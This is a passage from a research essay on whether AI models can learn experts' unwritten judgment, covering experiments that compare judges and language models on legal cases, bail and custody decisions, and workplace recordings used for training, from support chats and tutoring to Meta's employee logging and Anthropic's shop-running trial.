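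The experiment varied two things independently, in a 2 × 2 design. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) describe the materials in more detail in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*. Each judge received one of two earlier decisions by the tribunal, one supporting the conviction and the other weakly supporting its reversal. Each judge also read about one of two defendants, either a regretful, conciliatory Croat or a hateful, nationalist Serb. The defendant's attitude might properly affect his sentence, but it had no legal bearing on whether he had committed the crime. Because the researchers assigned the earlier decision and the defendant at random, any difference between groups of judges had to come from the precedent, the defendant or chance.

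In Spamann and Klöhn's study, the precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors they surveyed had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

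Someone who read only the judges' reasons would therefore have got the case backwards. The reasons also don't show whether the judges hid their sympathies or were unaware of them, as shoppers were unaware that they preferred the stockings on the right.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. With about 16 judges for each defendant, the margin of error on a gap of 45 points is roughly 30 points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 15 to 75 points. The precedent may also have had a moderate effect that couldn't be detected with so few judges.

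### The same appeal in seven countries

Spamann and Klöhn later worked with researchers abroad to run the experiment on judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India. They also added a much stronger precedent, a disguised version of the tribunal's actual decision on the same facts. The sample was 299 judges, including 29 of the Americans.

The judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction more often, but by only 9 percentage points, which could just about be chance. The difference between judges who read different precedents was 5 or 6 points, which could more easily be chance. Even among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the difference was only 10 or 11 points, which could also be chance.

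The Americans made up about a tenth of this sample. If the gap among them was still about 45 points, they account for about 4 points of the overall 9-point gap, which leaves a gap of about 5 points among the other 270 judges. The large gap found in 2016 may be specific to American judges, or partly due to chance. The larger study is stronger evidence that sympathy has some influence than that it dominates the law.

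Spamann and colleagues accept that law can constrain judges. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the constitution protects same-sex marriage, every American court followed the ruling, including courts that had previously decided the other way. But Spamann and colleagues suspect precedent has little effect when no earlier case is directly on point, even though judges may cite dozens of cases.

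Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, analysed the Chinese participants separately. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small set of official Guiding Cases, and most Chinese judges say in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal role. But of the judges who received the strong precedent for the defendant, 60% reversed his conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those who received the other two precedents. Most judges opened the precedent before the statute, but only 29% mentioned it in their reasons.

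American judges discussed a precedent that had no detectable effect on their decisions, while most Chinese judges did not mention one that apparently had a large effect. In both countries the judges wrote what their profession expects an opinion to contain. The Chinese result calls for some caution because the study covered seven countries, which gave it seven chances to find a large effect. In India, every judge who received the strongest precedent for reversal still upheld the conviction. If the Chinese result is right, a model trained on Chinese judgments could learn that later judgments tend to agree with earlier ones, even though judges rarely cite earlier cases.

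### Students, GPT-4o and GPT-5

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared the American judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. The students' decisions varied with the precedent but not with the defendant, the opposite of the pattern among the judges.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the appeal to GPT-4o, which decided it as the students had. They tried several wordings of the instructions to get it to act more like the judges. The first version of their paper reported little success, and a later version reported none.

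| Who decided the appeal | Effect of the precedent | Effect of the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| 32 US federal judges | None detected | 45 points |
| 299 judges in seven countries, including most of the Americans | 5 to 6 points, perhaps chance | 9 points, borderline |
| 91 US law students | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a *formalist* judge, meaning one who considers only the legal rules. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*. A statute allows 15 days for an appeal, and a party files on day 16 because the lawyer was in hospital. A formalist dismisses the appeal because the statute contains no exception. Another judge might accept it because dismissal would be unfair and would not serve the purpose of the deadline.

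The second comparison uses a more ordinary case. In *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a claim for damages after a car accident. The judges had to decide which state's law applied, and in some versions of the facts that law seemed to cap the damages. The researchers varied what the law required, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the judges had to choose the applicable law by a *rule* or a *standard*. A rule might require the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard might require the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute.

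Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. In a 2021 version of the paper, they also reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. They claimed stronger evidence in that version that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but later weakened that claim.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5, which followed the law under both the rule and the standard. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was small enough to be chance. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of Posner's April 2026 lecture, adds that some of the judges made factual or legal errors, while the models made none.

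The models were more consistent than the judges, but asking one model to decide a case many times is closer to asking one judge many times than to asking many judges. Sixty-one judges with different careers can be expected to disagree somewhat even if each is perfectly consistent. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are also no longer among the most capable models, and a result about two models from one company may not hold for their successors.

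### Why the models followed the law

In his lecture, Posner explained that models learn from what he called the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, without access to the motives and institutional pressures behind it. The students fit this explanation, since they had read many opinions but decided no cases. The law professors fit it too, because their mistaken prediction shows that people can spend a career on legal writing and still misjudge what influences judges.

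But published opinions come with outcomes. If sympathetic defendants win more often, and the opinions describe the defendants, then the rulings contain some evidence of the effect. That evidence might be too weak for a model to learn from, particularly if the true effect is nearer 5 points than 45. Judges may also remove it, because they write up the facts after they have decided and can leave out a defendant's regret if the law treats it as irrelevant. The opinion of a judge who gave way to sympathy might then be identical to that of a judge who didn't, and a model could not tell them apart, just as it could not tell apart the two committees with the same archive.

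Language models can recover a good deal that a legal document doesn't state. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest. People without legal training were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and language models 88%. When Arbel and Hoffman reversed the direction of other terms, the models' predictions shifted accordingly, so they weren't based only on what contracts usually contain.

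Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and a third from the language of the particular contract. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal and right about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. An unusual term is more like a judge's departure from the rule, but it should still be easier to infer than the judge's real reason. The parties wrote the term down and drafted the rest of the contract to fit it, while a judge moved by sympathy may write an opinion that fits a different reason.

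The main rival explanation is post-training, which both models had undergone. Developers and raters probably prefer answers that state the law correctly and apply it evenly. A developer would have good reason to discourage a model from treating a Serb and a Croat differently, even if the model had learned from text that people do. GPT-4o came out before OpenAI's first models trained at length to reason toward checkable answers, so that kind of training can't be the whole cause, but training on human ratings could be.

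Prompting may have failed because GPT-4o never learned how judges respond to defendants, or because post-training kept it from using what it had learned. Its training data probably included accounts of the 2016 experiment, which had been in print for years. Researchers could separate the two possibilities by asking a model to predict what a group of federal judges decided, rather than decide the case itself. They could also give a base model the appeal as an unfinished judgment, once with each defendant. If the base model favoured the Croat and the post-trained model didn't, post-training would be responsible.

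The models may also have treated the case as an exam question. A tidy file with one legal question resembles a law school exam problem, and sample answers to such problems apply the rule. This could explain the students' decisions too, since students have a strong incentive to show that they know the law, while judges are not graded and are used to deciding what happens to a defendant.

### Wisdom or bias

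If the models did miss something that judges know, that would be a loss only if knowing it makes judges better. Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social consequences. They add that GPT-4o decided nearly the same way as the students, so anyone who thinks judges are better at judging than students should also think they are better at it than GPT-4o.

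This second argument is inconclusive, because judges could be better than students overall and still have picked up some bad habits. New drivers, for example, may keep to the speed limit more carefully than experienced ones and still be worse drivers. There is some evidence that experience reduces certain biases. Arbel and Hoffman cite a 2016 study by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which lawyers' readings of legal texts were less subject to motivated reasoning than those of students or the public, but they note that Spamann and Klöhn's result points the other way.

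The experiments involve quite different departures from the law. The war crimes result is hard to see as wise. The facts were agreed, so the Serb's hatred was no evidence about what he had done, and a judge who disliked him could have taken that into account when sentencing him. Accepting the appeal of the lawyer in hospital looks much more like good judgment, since most people would understand it as soon as they heard the reason.

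The car accident falls somewhere between them. The judges who awarded full compensation probably weren't favouring an appealing victim, because sympathy had no detectable effect. They may have thought a cap was unjust to anyone with real injuries, or they may have misunderstood a difficult question about which state's law applied. Their written reasons could help show which, because a judge's mistakes about the law or the facts usually appear there.

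Outside the laboratory, a judge may also depart from a rule because of facts that the researcher doesn't have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, set this out for predictions such as whether a defendant will reoffend:

machine's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

Here X is what the records contain, such as age and past convictions. U is what the judge knows about the case that the records lack, such as signs of remorse. ε is noise, such as cues with little or no predictive value, or the judge's tiredness. The functions f and g are how the machine and the judge, respectively, turn information into a prediction. A departure may be wise if it comes from U, but is a mistake if it comes from ε.

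Remorse can be either, depending on the question. It may help to predict whether someone will offend again, but it has no bearing on whether supplying an army amounts to aiding and abetting. In the experiments, judges and models had the same papers, so U was empty except for whatever the judges brought from their careers.

Where researchers can check predictions, judges are sometimes less accurate than computer programs. Manchanda and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues on bail in New York City, in which a program predicted better than judges which defendants would fail to appear in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the evidence from such comparisons mixed. They point out that judges often override a program's recommendation, and that little is known about when this improves the decision. Even a perfect record of who returned to court wouldn't show whether a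 bail decision was fair, because a judge may weigh more than the risk that a defendant won't appear.

### Twenty-one magistrates in Houston

Manchanda and colleagues studied real departures from simple rules. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, magistrates decide after a short hearing whether to release a defendant on a personal bond or require bail money. Using 22,361 cases from 21 magistrates, the researchers fitted small decision trees to each magistrate's decisions. These trees are short sequences of questions about factors such as age and earlier warrants.

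The researchers found every decision tree that fitted a magistrate's decisions nearly as well as the best one, then set aside the roughly 18% of cases that all of these trees got wrong. On the remaining cases, a tree with no more than five levels of questions matched at least 85% of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Excluding the cases the trees got wrong makes the magistrates look more rule-bound than they were.

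Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of the cases that did not fit the rule and could explain them all. Some came from errors on the form, and others from charges in other counties that were missing from the data. The rest depended on details that had come up at the hearing. In one pair of cases, two men with similar records faced the same charge of family assault, but the magistrate released only one because the other's violence had been worse. The researchers call all of these cases noise. That is reasonable for fitting rules, but the cases that depended on details from the hearing contain the judgment that a simple rule leaves out.

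In these cases, the magistrates' notes gave a plausible reason for the departure. So written reasons sometimes reflect the real reasons for a decision, and a brief note on a working form may be more useful than a polished opinion. However, the researchers assumed the notes were accurate and had no experiment to check them against. In the fitted models, whether the defendant was African American ranked among the 15 most important facts for 12 of the 21 magistrates, which suggests another kind of influence. This may reflect bias, or race may stand in for something else that the data didn't include.

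If magistrates departed from the rules because of a wisdom that experienced magistrates share, their rulings should tend to agree. When the researchers matched similar cases, magistrates agreed with their own earlier rulings 76% of the time, but with a colleague's ruling only about 55% of the time. The trees for two of the magistrates differed in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. The two magistrates can't both be right about young defendants unless their cases differ in ways the records don't show.

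This counts against shared wisdom, though some magistrates could still be wiser than others. A more direct test would be to show judges what had influenced their decisions. Few would say, on reflection, that the Serb's hatred was a good reason to uphold his conviction. Judges who ignored the cap on damages might well stand by their awards and explain why. A departure that judges still defend after learning its cause may be wrong, but it is at least part of what they are trying to do, so it is a better one for a model to copy.

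### Training on one judge at a time

A model of "the judge" averages over judges who disagree, so it may miss what is distinctive about each. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, tested this on custody disputes in French courts of appeal. French law lists factors a judge may consider when deciding where a child will live, but doesn't say how to weigh them. Zambrano collected 18,937 rulings from 2007 to 2017, each placing a child with the mother, the father or both in turn. A language model extracted the facts of each case from the text, and a simpler program learned to predict the outcome from them.

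Some of the programs learned from a single judge's rulings, and another learned from the rulings of many judges. The best single-judge program scored 93% on a measure that counts both false predictions and missed ones. The many-judge program scored 83%, although it had learned from 20 to 100 times as many rulings. The single-judge programs did worse on other judges' cases.

These results suggest that rulings record judges' stable habits that the law doesn't state, and that adding text from other people can obscure them. That would help explain why a general language model doesn't decide like any particular judge. But some of the difference between judges may come from where they work. Fathers got the child in 30% of the rulings from Agen and 16% of those from Paris, and a program trained on one judge's rulings also learns about the families in that judge's district.

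A more serious difficulty is that the facts came from the rulings themselves. A judge who has decided for the mother may describe the father's flat as cramped, and a program that predicts the outcome from "cramped flat" has partly learned how the judge justifies decisions. Any model that learns to judge from published opinions has the same problem, and could score very well on old rulings but badly on a new file, where nobody has yet decided which facts to stress.

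To avoid this, researchers could train a model on what the parties filed before each decision and how the judge ruled, leaving out the judge's reasons. They could then change one detail in a new file, as Spamann and Klöhn did, and see whether the model's decision changed as the judge's would. Comparing this model with a second one trained on the same judge's reasons would show how much the stated reasons differ from the judge's practice. American federal courts provide many of the necessary filings for a fee, but custody files are usually confidential, and even a complete set of filings leaves out what the judge saw and heard at the hearing.

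## Recording work itself to supply what documents lack, 2023 to 2026

Employers can record much of what court files and minutes leave out, because most office work takes place on the employer's own computers and phone lines. Many employers kept such recordings long before anyone used them to train AI. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90% of American firms said they monitored their workers in some way, and 55% said they monitored the content of workers' communications.

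A recording of work is often a fuller trace than an archive holds, because nobody decides afterwards whether a case is worth writing up. Since about 2023, companies and researchers have used these recordings, along with experts' labels, to teach AI systems how skilled people work. If a model improves a lot when it learns from them, either the text it learned from earlier lacked something, or the model had failed to learn or use what the text contained.

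### Customer support chats

The best-known study is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by text chat for a large software company. The company gave them an assistant, built on one of OpenAI's language models, that read each chat as it happened and suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet.

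The developers had trained the assistant on the company's earlier chats. Cullen and colleagues explain that developers of such tools often label each transcript with measures such as its length and with whether the agent was a recognised top performer. The model then learns to write what the best agents write.

Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced gained roughly twice that, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

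Two findings suggest that skilled agents' habits spread to the others. After the assistant arrived, less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones. During software outages, agents who had been using the assistant still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something from the suggestions they had been sending.

The study can't show how much of this came from the recorded chats. The underlying model had already learned from a vast amount of ordinary text, and no group of agents used that model without the added training on the company's chats. Agents' messages would also become more alike if everyone got suggestions from the same system, whatever it had learned from. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which an individual agent had seldom met but which appeared in the chats often enough for the system to learn. The company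 had few chats about the rarest problems.

Customer support suits this method because a company can soon see whether a customer's problem went away. Even so, only 64% of the customer-service agents surveyed in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a report on a field experiment at Alibaba, agreed that an assistant's suggestions were good, while 77% agreed that the suggestions made them faster.

### What tutors say and what they write to a child

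Tutoring is harder to score, because a reply that gets a child to the right answer may teach her nothing. Tutoring by chat is also a good test of what experts can explain, because the tutor teaches entirely through text. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) compared experts' own account of how they respond to mistakes with one a model inferred from their replies.

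They used 700 maths tutoring chats that another team, Wang and colleagues, had published. Each excerpt ends with a child in first to fifth grade making a mistake. It comes with the novice tutor's reply and one that an expert teacher later wrote for the researchers. In one, a child says that Mike, who had 4 cookies and ate 3, has 10 left. The novice called it a good try and awarded a point. The expert suggested drawing the 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike ate.

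Wang's team had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a framework with three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options, such as asking a question or giving a hint.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the chats, with both replies, and asked it to extract the thinking process of expert math teachers. A typical result had eight steps, starting with identifying the mistake, acknowledging the student's effort, and clarifying the concept, and ending with encouragement. GPT-4o also wrote guidance based on the chats but limited to three steps, and guidance without seeing any chats. The other two of the five conditions were the experts' framework and no guidance.

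In the first study, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes under each condition. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored maths read one kind of guidance, or none, and replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o then scored all the replies from 0 to 10. In the first study, each score averaged how useful, caring and human-sounding the reply was. The second study left out how human the replies sounded because people had written them.

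| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points behind the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, without the chats | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from the chats | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o's, from the chats, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The guidance from the chats beat the experts' framework in both studies, by 0.25 points for GPT-4o and 0.52 points for the novices. Cho and colleagues interpret this as support for Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. The experts' replies contained know-how that had not come out in their interviews, and a model could put some of it into words.

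The results don't fully support that conclusion. The experts' framework classifies replies into ten strategies but doesn't tell a novice which one to use, while GPT-4o's eight steps read like instructions. When GPT-4o's guidance from the chats was limited to three steps, it was no longer detectably better than the experts' framework in either study. So the format accounts for at least part of the advantage.

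The improvement was also mostly in tone. Compared with the experts' framework, the guidance from the chats raised scores for caring by 0.45 points in the first study and 0.82 in the second, but usefulness showed no statistically significant difference in either. About 60% of the replies that novices wrote with this guidance began with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try", which teachers are unlikely to need a machine to suggest.

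### A model as the judge

GPT-4o gave the scores, and it also wrote the guidance and, in the first study, the replies. Its average scores for the experts' replies and its own unguided replies differed by only about 0.04 points. Either expert teachers respond to mistakes no better than an unguided language model, or the scores miss something that experts do well.

To check GPT-4o's scoring, Cho and colleagues also had the replies scored by Grok, a model from another company, and the pattern of results was similar. Eight people with experience of tutoring maths also rated 40 replies without knowing which condition they came from. Their ratings put the replies in much the same order as GPT-4o's (rank correlation .71), with the strongest agreement on caring (.79) and weaker agreement on usefulness (.54). This shows that GPT-4o's scores are a fairly good substitute for an experienced tutor's opinion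 of a reply, but nobody measured whether the children would have learned more.

In a more informative comparison, Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o general advice on correcting students, taken from the websites of two American colleges, instead of the guidance from the chats. The overall scores did not differ significantly. The guidance from the chats scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher on usefulness, while the colleges' advice did at least as well on caring. Public writing apparently contains plenty of good advice about being kind to a child who has made a mistake. The recorded replies added something about how to correct the mistake, if the rater's weaker scores for usefulness can be trusted.

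Newer models may gain less from the recordings. When the researchers repeated the first study with two of Anthropic's models from late 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, guidance from the chats was not significantly better than guidance the same model wrote without them. Perhaps the newer models had already learned most of this know-how from other text, or perhaps their scores had less room to rise. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and much weaker model, gained nothing from any of the guidance it had written. So whether a set of chats contains know-how depends partly on the reader, as Polanyi thought was true of maxims.

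Cho and colleagues also varied the number of chats. The scores were low and erratic with one to three chats, and settled at a high level with enough of them. The researchers argue that the model must therefore be learning how experts decide, not just copying their style. But learning a style also takes more than three examples. The comparison with the colleges' advice is clearer evidence because it separates usefulness from tone.

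### An investor's taste, in words and in labels

Tutors' replies show their judgment directly. In many jobs the judgment leaves no text behind, as when an analyst glances at an article and moves on, so an employer has to ask for it. Staff at the hedge fund Bridgewater did this with documents that its investors sort every day, and described the results in June 2026 in Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*. (Thinking Machines Lab sells the training software they used.)

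Three of the six tasks were about relevance, such as judging whether an article matters to a senior investment professional or whether a central bank's document contains hints about future interest rates. The other three were mostly about finding where the boilerplate in a document or email begins. Each model's score was the percentage of documents on which it agreed with Bridgewater's investors.

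| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leading commercial models, told only what the task was | about 50% |
| Best commercial model, with instructions from experts | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, an open model, before training | 44.8% |
| The same model after a standard form of training on labelled examples | 73.5% |
| The same model after an improved form of training | 84.7% |

Bridgewater concludes that an instruction can convey only the intuition an expert can put into words, while training lets a model develop its own judgment. The trained model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best commercial one. But most of the progress came from better instructions, which raised the commercial models' scores by as much as 28 points, while the trained model scored only another 6.5 points higher. With standard training, it still scored below the best result from instructions, and the rest of its improvement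 came from changes to the training method. The comparison also involves different models, so it can't show how much of an investor's judgment instructions can't convey.

One of those instructions shows how experts come to say more than they could at first. Models kept flagging news of small companies going public, which is clearly relevant to finance but too minor for Bridgewater, whose investors care about whole economies. The experts suggested sorting articles into three groups: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. Some of what Bridgewater calls taste was this distinction, which nobody had needed to draw before. The doctors who built MYCIN also found missing rules when they saw the program make a mistake.

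Bridgewater also had difficulty getting good labels. It first bought them from vendors whose labellers lacked expertise, and many of the labels were wrong. To save its experts' time, it trained a model on these labels and asked the experts to review only the examples where the model disagreed with the label it had learned from. This catches occasional slips well. But if the labellers made the same mistake consistently, the model would learn it and agree with them, so no expert would see those examples.

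The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the numbers come from the companies' own internal evaluation. They also measure agreement with investors, not whether the investors were right. Bridgewater could in principle check later whether the articles its staff called important mattered to markets, but it doesn't report doing so.

### Clicks and keystrokes at Meta

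Labeling takes experts away from their work, which Meta tried to avoid by recording its staff while they worked. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that in April 2026 the company began installing software on its American employees' computers that recorded their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took some screenshots. TechSpot reports that the program, the Model Capability Initiative, covered more than 200 apps and websites.

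Meta had the modest aim of teaching its models to handle dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts better. According to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, Meta thought the models still struggled with these, though they were already good at coding and research. People use menus thousands of times without writing about how they do it, so ordinary text contains little of this knowledge. It is what Collins calls relational knowledge, because anyone could describe it if there were a reason to.

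Similar recordings could still reveal some habits of judgment. The members of the hardship committee all read the bank statements before the personal statement, though none of them has ever mentioned it. A log of which file each member opened first would show this habit within a week. It might also show that one member went back to the rent figure four times before she agreed to an award. It wouldn't show what she was wondering about, and if she settled the matter by phoning a tutor, the log would show only a pause.

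Employees objected at once. They could not opt out, and they worried that the software would capture passwords and immigration documents, or help train systems that would replace them. More than 1,800 signed a petition. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later that month an engineer found that people across the company could see the data, which reportedly included private conversations. Meta switched the program off within hours. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described it as suspended in mid-September.

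Meta has published no comparison of models trained with and without the recordings, so people outside the company cannot tell how useful they were. NDTV reports that a manager said in July that Meta had not used them to train its latest models. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, reportedly said that they had been more useful than expected.

### What workers keep to themselves

The protest at Meta was about software that people couldn't avoid, but workers can also protect their know-how quietly by writing less down. Cullen and colleagues studied this with an online survey of 1,039 employed Americans. More than 80% said they had at least some expertise in dealing with clients or managing projects that went beyond their firm's documents and training materials. People may overrate how special their knowledge is, but these self-reports agree with what Collins found among laser builders.

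As part of an experiment in the survey, all respondents watched a short video about what AI can do at work. For a randomly chosen group, the video added that companies can train such systems on records of their employees' work. People in this group said they would be more likely than the others to refuse extra monitoring and to avoid documenting what they did. Among respondents who had useful information in private messages or in their own conversations with AI, those in this group were about 6% less willing to share it with an employer.

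People may act differently from how they say they would in a survey. A March 2026 version of the paper added a choice with money at stake, according to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute that the website iAfrica republished. The researchers offered 971 participants a $10 bonus for letting their past survey answers train AI. Of those who had seen the video about training data, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. That is a large effect for one short video, but survey answers are very different from the know-how people rely on for their living.

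Cullen and colleagues also built a mathematical model to show why it can be rational for workers to withhold what they know. What a worker reveals this year helps the firm train a system that could do part of her job next year, which weakens her position in her next pay negotiation. Most workers in the survey wanted the right to sell their own data, but in the model this could backfire. Suppose two advisers know the same things, and recordings of either one would be enough to train an assistant worth £1,000 a month to the university. If one refuses to sell, the university can use the other's recordings, so neither can charge much for hers. If they bargain together, the university has no other source of recordings, and they can claim a share of the £1,000.

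The people with the rarest expertise may have the most to lose by revealing it, so they may hold back the most when recorded. The recordings would then contain too little of that expertise, just as the secretary's minutes contained too few exceptions, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help.

People may also change how they work when they are recorded. A panel member who knows software is logging her screen might open every attachment, even those she would normally skip, to look thorough. A model trained on her log would learn to open every attachment. Power expected audits to change work in a similar way, and recording makes the change harder to notice because the log is an accurate record of what she did.

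### A shop run without a shopkeeper's records

If workers are reluctant to be recorded, it matters how well a model can do the work using what it has already learned. Anthropic and Andon Labs tested this in 2025 with Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month without having been trained on recordings of shopkeepers. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work.

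The model lost money. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It stocked metal cubes in response to a joke request, then sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed out that this was odd, the model agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

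This failure doesn't show that the model's training text lacked the know-how. Books on running a shop warn against selling below cost, and the model immediately agreed when someone pointed out the problem with its discounts. It could state the policy but didn't follow it, just as Argyris's executives didn't follow their own advice. Anthropic suspected that post-training was partly responsible, because training the model to be helpful had made it more likely to grant discounts.

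Anthropic reported a second phase in December 2025. The shop had newer models, better tools for tracking costs and stock, and another model acting as chief executive, and it now made money in most weeks. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedure, such as making the model look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The chief executive helped less, since it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The models could still be easily persuaded. They were ready to agree to a contract for later delivery of onions at a fixed price, until somebody mentioned that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

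Too many things changed between the phases to tell how much each one contributed. Anthropic's staff were also unusual customers, because many of them enjoyed trying to trick the shop, and both sets of models are now old. Still, a written checklist seems to have fixed much of what looked like missing judgment, which is the opposite of what Oakeshott would have predicted, though it couldn't supply a sense of when a customer was joking.

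The shop was in one respect an easy case, because profit is easy to measure and the accounts showed within weeks that something was wrong. If Anthropic had asked the model to take good care of the shop's reputation, a month might have passed without anyone noticing a problem.

### Copying the people who score best

The customer-support company had to decide whose chats its assistant should imitate, and it chose agents with good results. Selecting people by a measure brings the measure back into imitation. Suppose an agent's score is the sum of two things that vary independently, how much she really helps customers and how good she is at looking efficient, for example by passing awkward customers to a colleague. If both are roughly normally distributed, then for an agent who scores above average,

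average share of her lead that is real help = V(help) ÷ [V(help) + V(looking efficient)]

where V is how much each one varies between agents, measured as a variance. If the two vary equally, an agent who scores 10 points above average owes only 5 of them, on average, to helping customers. A model trained on the top agents' chats will learn both habits. The company can find out how bad this is by checking whether customers come back with the same problem. Christiano's worry about easy measures therefore applies to imitation too, whenever somebody uses an easy measure to choose whom to imitate.

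For a hardship committee, nobody could work out the share. A university might copy the panel members whose decisions led to the fewest appeals, but some of them may have been generous to students who seemed likely to complain. Choosing members by reputation would avoid relying on appeals, but it would favour those whose colleagues liked them.

Training a model on every member's decisions doesn't solve the problem either. The model will tend to average out a member's occasional lapses, as Goldberg's equations did for clinicians, but it will keep any fault the members share. If they all distrust students who write fluently, the model will reproduce that distrust more consistently than any member. Bridgewater's model would likewise fail to account for a kind of news that all the firm's investors overlook, and its accuracy in matching their judgments would rise each time it did so.

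### Logs of one person at a time

Most of these recordings follow one worker. A support chat contains everything the agent and the customer wrote to each other, but not any question the agent asked a colleague before replying. The tutoring data contain even less of the original situation, because the experts had never met the child and read only the last four messages before the mistake. Binz and colleagues had much more complete records for Centaur, but only because experimenters controlled what each participant saw.

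Logging only one person's work could also miss the hardship committee's best check on false claims, which depended on the adviser and the finance officer together. The adviser's log shows that she sends some statements and not others, and the finance officer's shows that he spends a long time on certain files. Neither log looks remarkable by itself, but someone who compared their times could see that one habit triggered the other, and a model trained on both might learn this.

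Recording a whole office could therefore capture some collective know-how that individual logs miss. But it would have to include people's messages to one another, and private conversations were among the things that caused alarm at Meta. Cautious staff would make their frankest remarks elsewhere. The university could also record the committee's calls to tutors, but it would have to tell the tutors, and some would then say less about their students.
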